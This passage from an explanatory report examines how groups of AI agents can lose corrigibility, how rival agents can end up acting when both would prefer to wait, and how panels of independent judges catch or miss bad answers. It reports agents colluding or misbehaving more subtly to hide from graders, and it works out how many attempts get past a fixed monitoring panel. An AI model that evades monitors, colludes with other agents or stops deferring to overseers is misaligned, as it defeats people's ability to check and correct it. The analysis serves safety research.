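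If a second agent is also going to act, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the first agent's action adds 0.55 instead of 0.4. This is above the limit of 0.5, so the first agent no longer waits, even though it would have passed a corrigibility test on its own.

The same formula can also make an agent more willing to defer. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 less than the sum of their separate values, an agent that would have acted alone for an expected gain of 0.6 now expects to add only 0.45, so it waits. Agrawal and colleagues concentrate on the harmful case, in which the presence of other agents makes an agent less willing to defer. They also prove that when the values are additive, agents that are corrigible alone remain so in a group of any size.

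Their separate example involves two rival national cyber-defence systems. If the other system is switched off, an agent gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each is corrigible alone. If both wait, each gets 6. But an agent that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both can therefore end up acting, and getting 3 each, because each expects the other to act. Agrawal and colleagues say it is unclear whether such failures get worse with more than two agents.

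### When extra agents protect a proxy

The case for adding agents is that some will have a reason to correct the others. Employees of a competing developer helped expose the private testing on Chatbot Arena. In California's electricity market, traders who rushed to exploit a large price gap reversed the gap the next day.

A rival protects a proxy in this way only if it can see the error and gain by exposing it or trading against it, and only if someone acts on what the rival reveals. The laboratories that Smaldino and McElreath simulated often lacked the incentive to expose errors, because replications earned less credit than new findings. Sellers that keep prices high together have no incentive to expose each other.

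Extra judges can help even if they have nothing to gain. Suppose a bad answer gets past any one judge 20% of the time. If three judges have independent blind spots and all must approve, it gets through 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one judge would still let through 20%. But using different judges can also mean rejecting more good answers, since those have to satisfy every judge too. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, three independent judges will reject about 27%.

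With enough attempts, a bad answer will get past any fixed panel of judges. With 100 independent bad attempts, the chance that at least one gets past all three varied judges is about 55%. With 1,000, it is almost certain. Each additional independent judge offsets a fivefold increase in the number of attempts, but adding a copy of an existing judge offsets nothing. If an organisation adds agents faster than it adds independent checks, more bad answers will therefore get through.

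Varied judges are especially useful against heavy tails if the organiser combines their scores sensibly. With the power-law errors from the contest above, one judge makes an error larger than 10 once in 100 cases. If three judges make independent errors and the organiser takes the middle score, that score has an error larger than 10 only about three times in 10,000. The average protects much less, because one enormous error can still dominate it. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining several metrics to make a proxy more robust, but they haven't tested it.

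Anderson recommends that developers monitor agents with different models, ideally from a different family, since copies may go wrong together. This is sensible advice, but it rests on his judgement rather than an experiment. Different families may still share blind spots if their developers use similar data and training methods, and the research on agents competing for scarce charging slots showed that variety does not help in every setting. Anderson also warns that agents under pressure to satisfy a grader may learn to misbehave more subtly, or collude to hide their misbehaviour from the grader.

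So the amplification argument holds for groups whose members make the same mistakes, reward each other's risk-taking, or divide a task until nobody is responsible for its purpose. The optimists are right when errors are independent and someone can check the answers, or when rivals profit from exposing a bad measure. Both can be true of a single group. Anthropic's agents could find flaws together because an arbiter checked them, while agents of the same kind talked each other into bad decisions.

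Manheim's forecast concerns better agents as well as more of them, but laboratory results on better agents are mixed. Mythos 5 was much better than other Claude models at pooling facts. Opus 4.5 nearly eliminated the ethics gap in two of the three settings Shen and colleagues tested, but not in the third, news recommendation.

These tests used groups built on a single model. Real systems will often mix old and new models, and Manheim notes that faster agents can more easily exploit slower, older ones. Improving the newest model could therefore reduce mistakes among the agents that use it while making agents still on older models easier to exploit.
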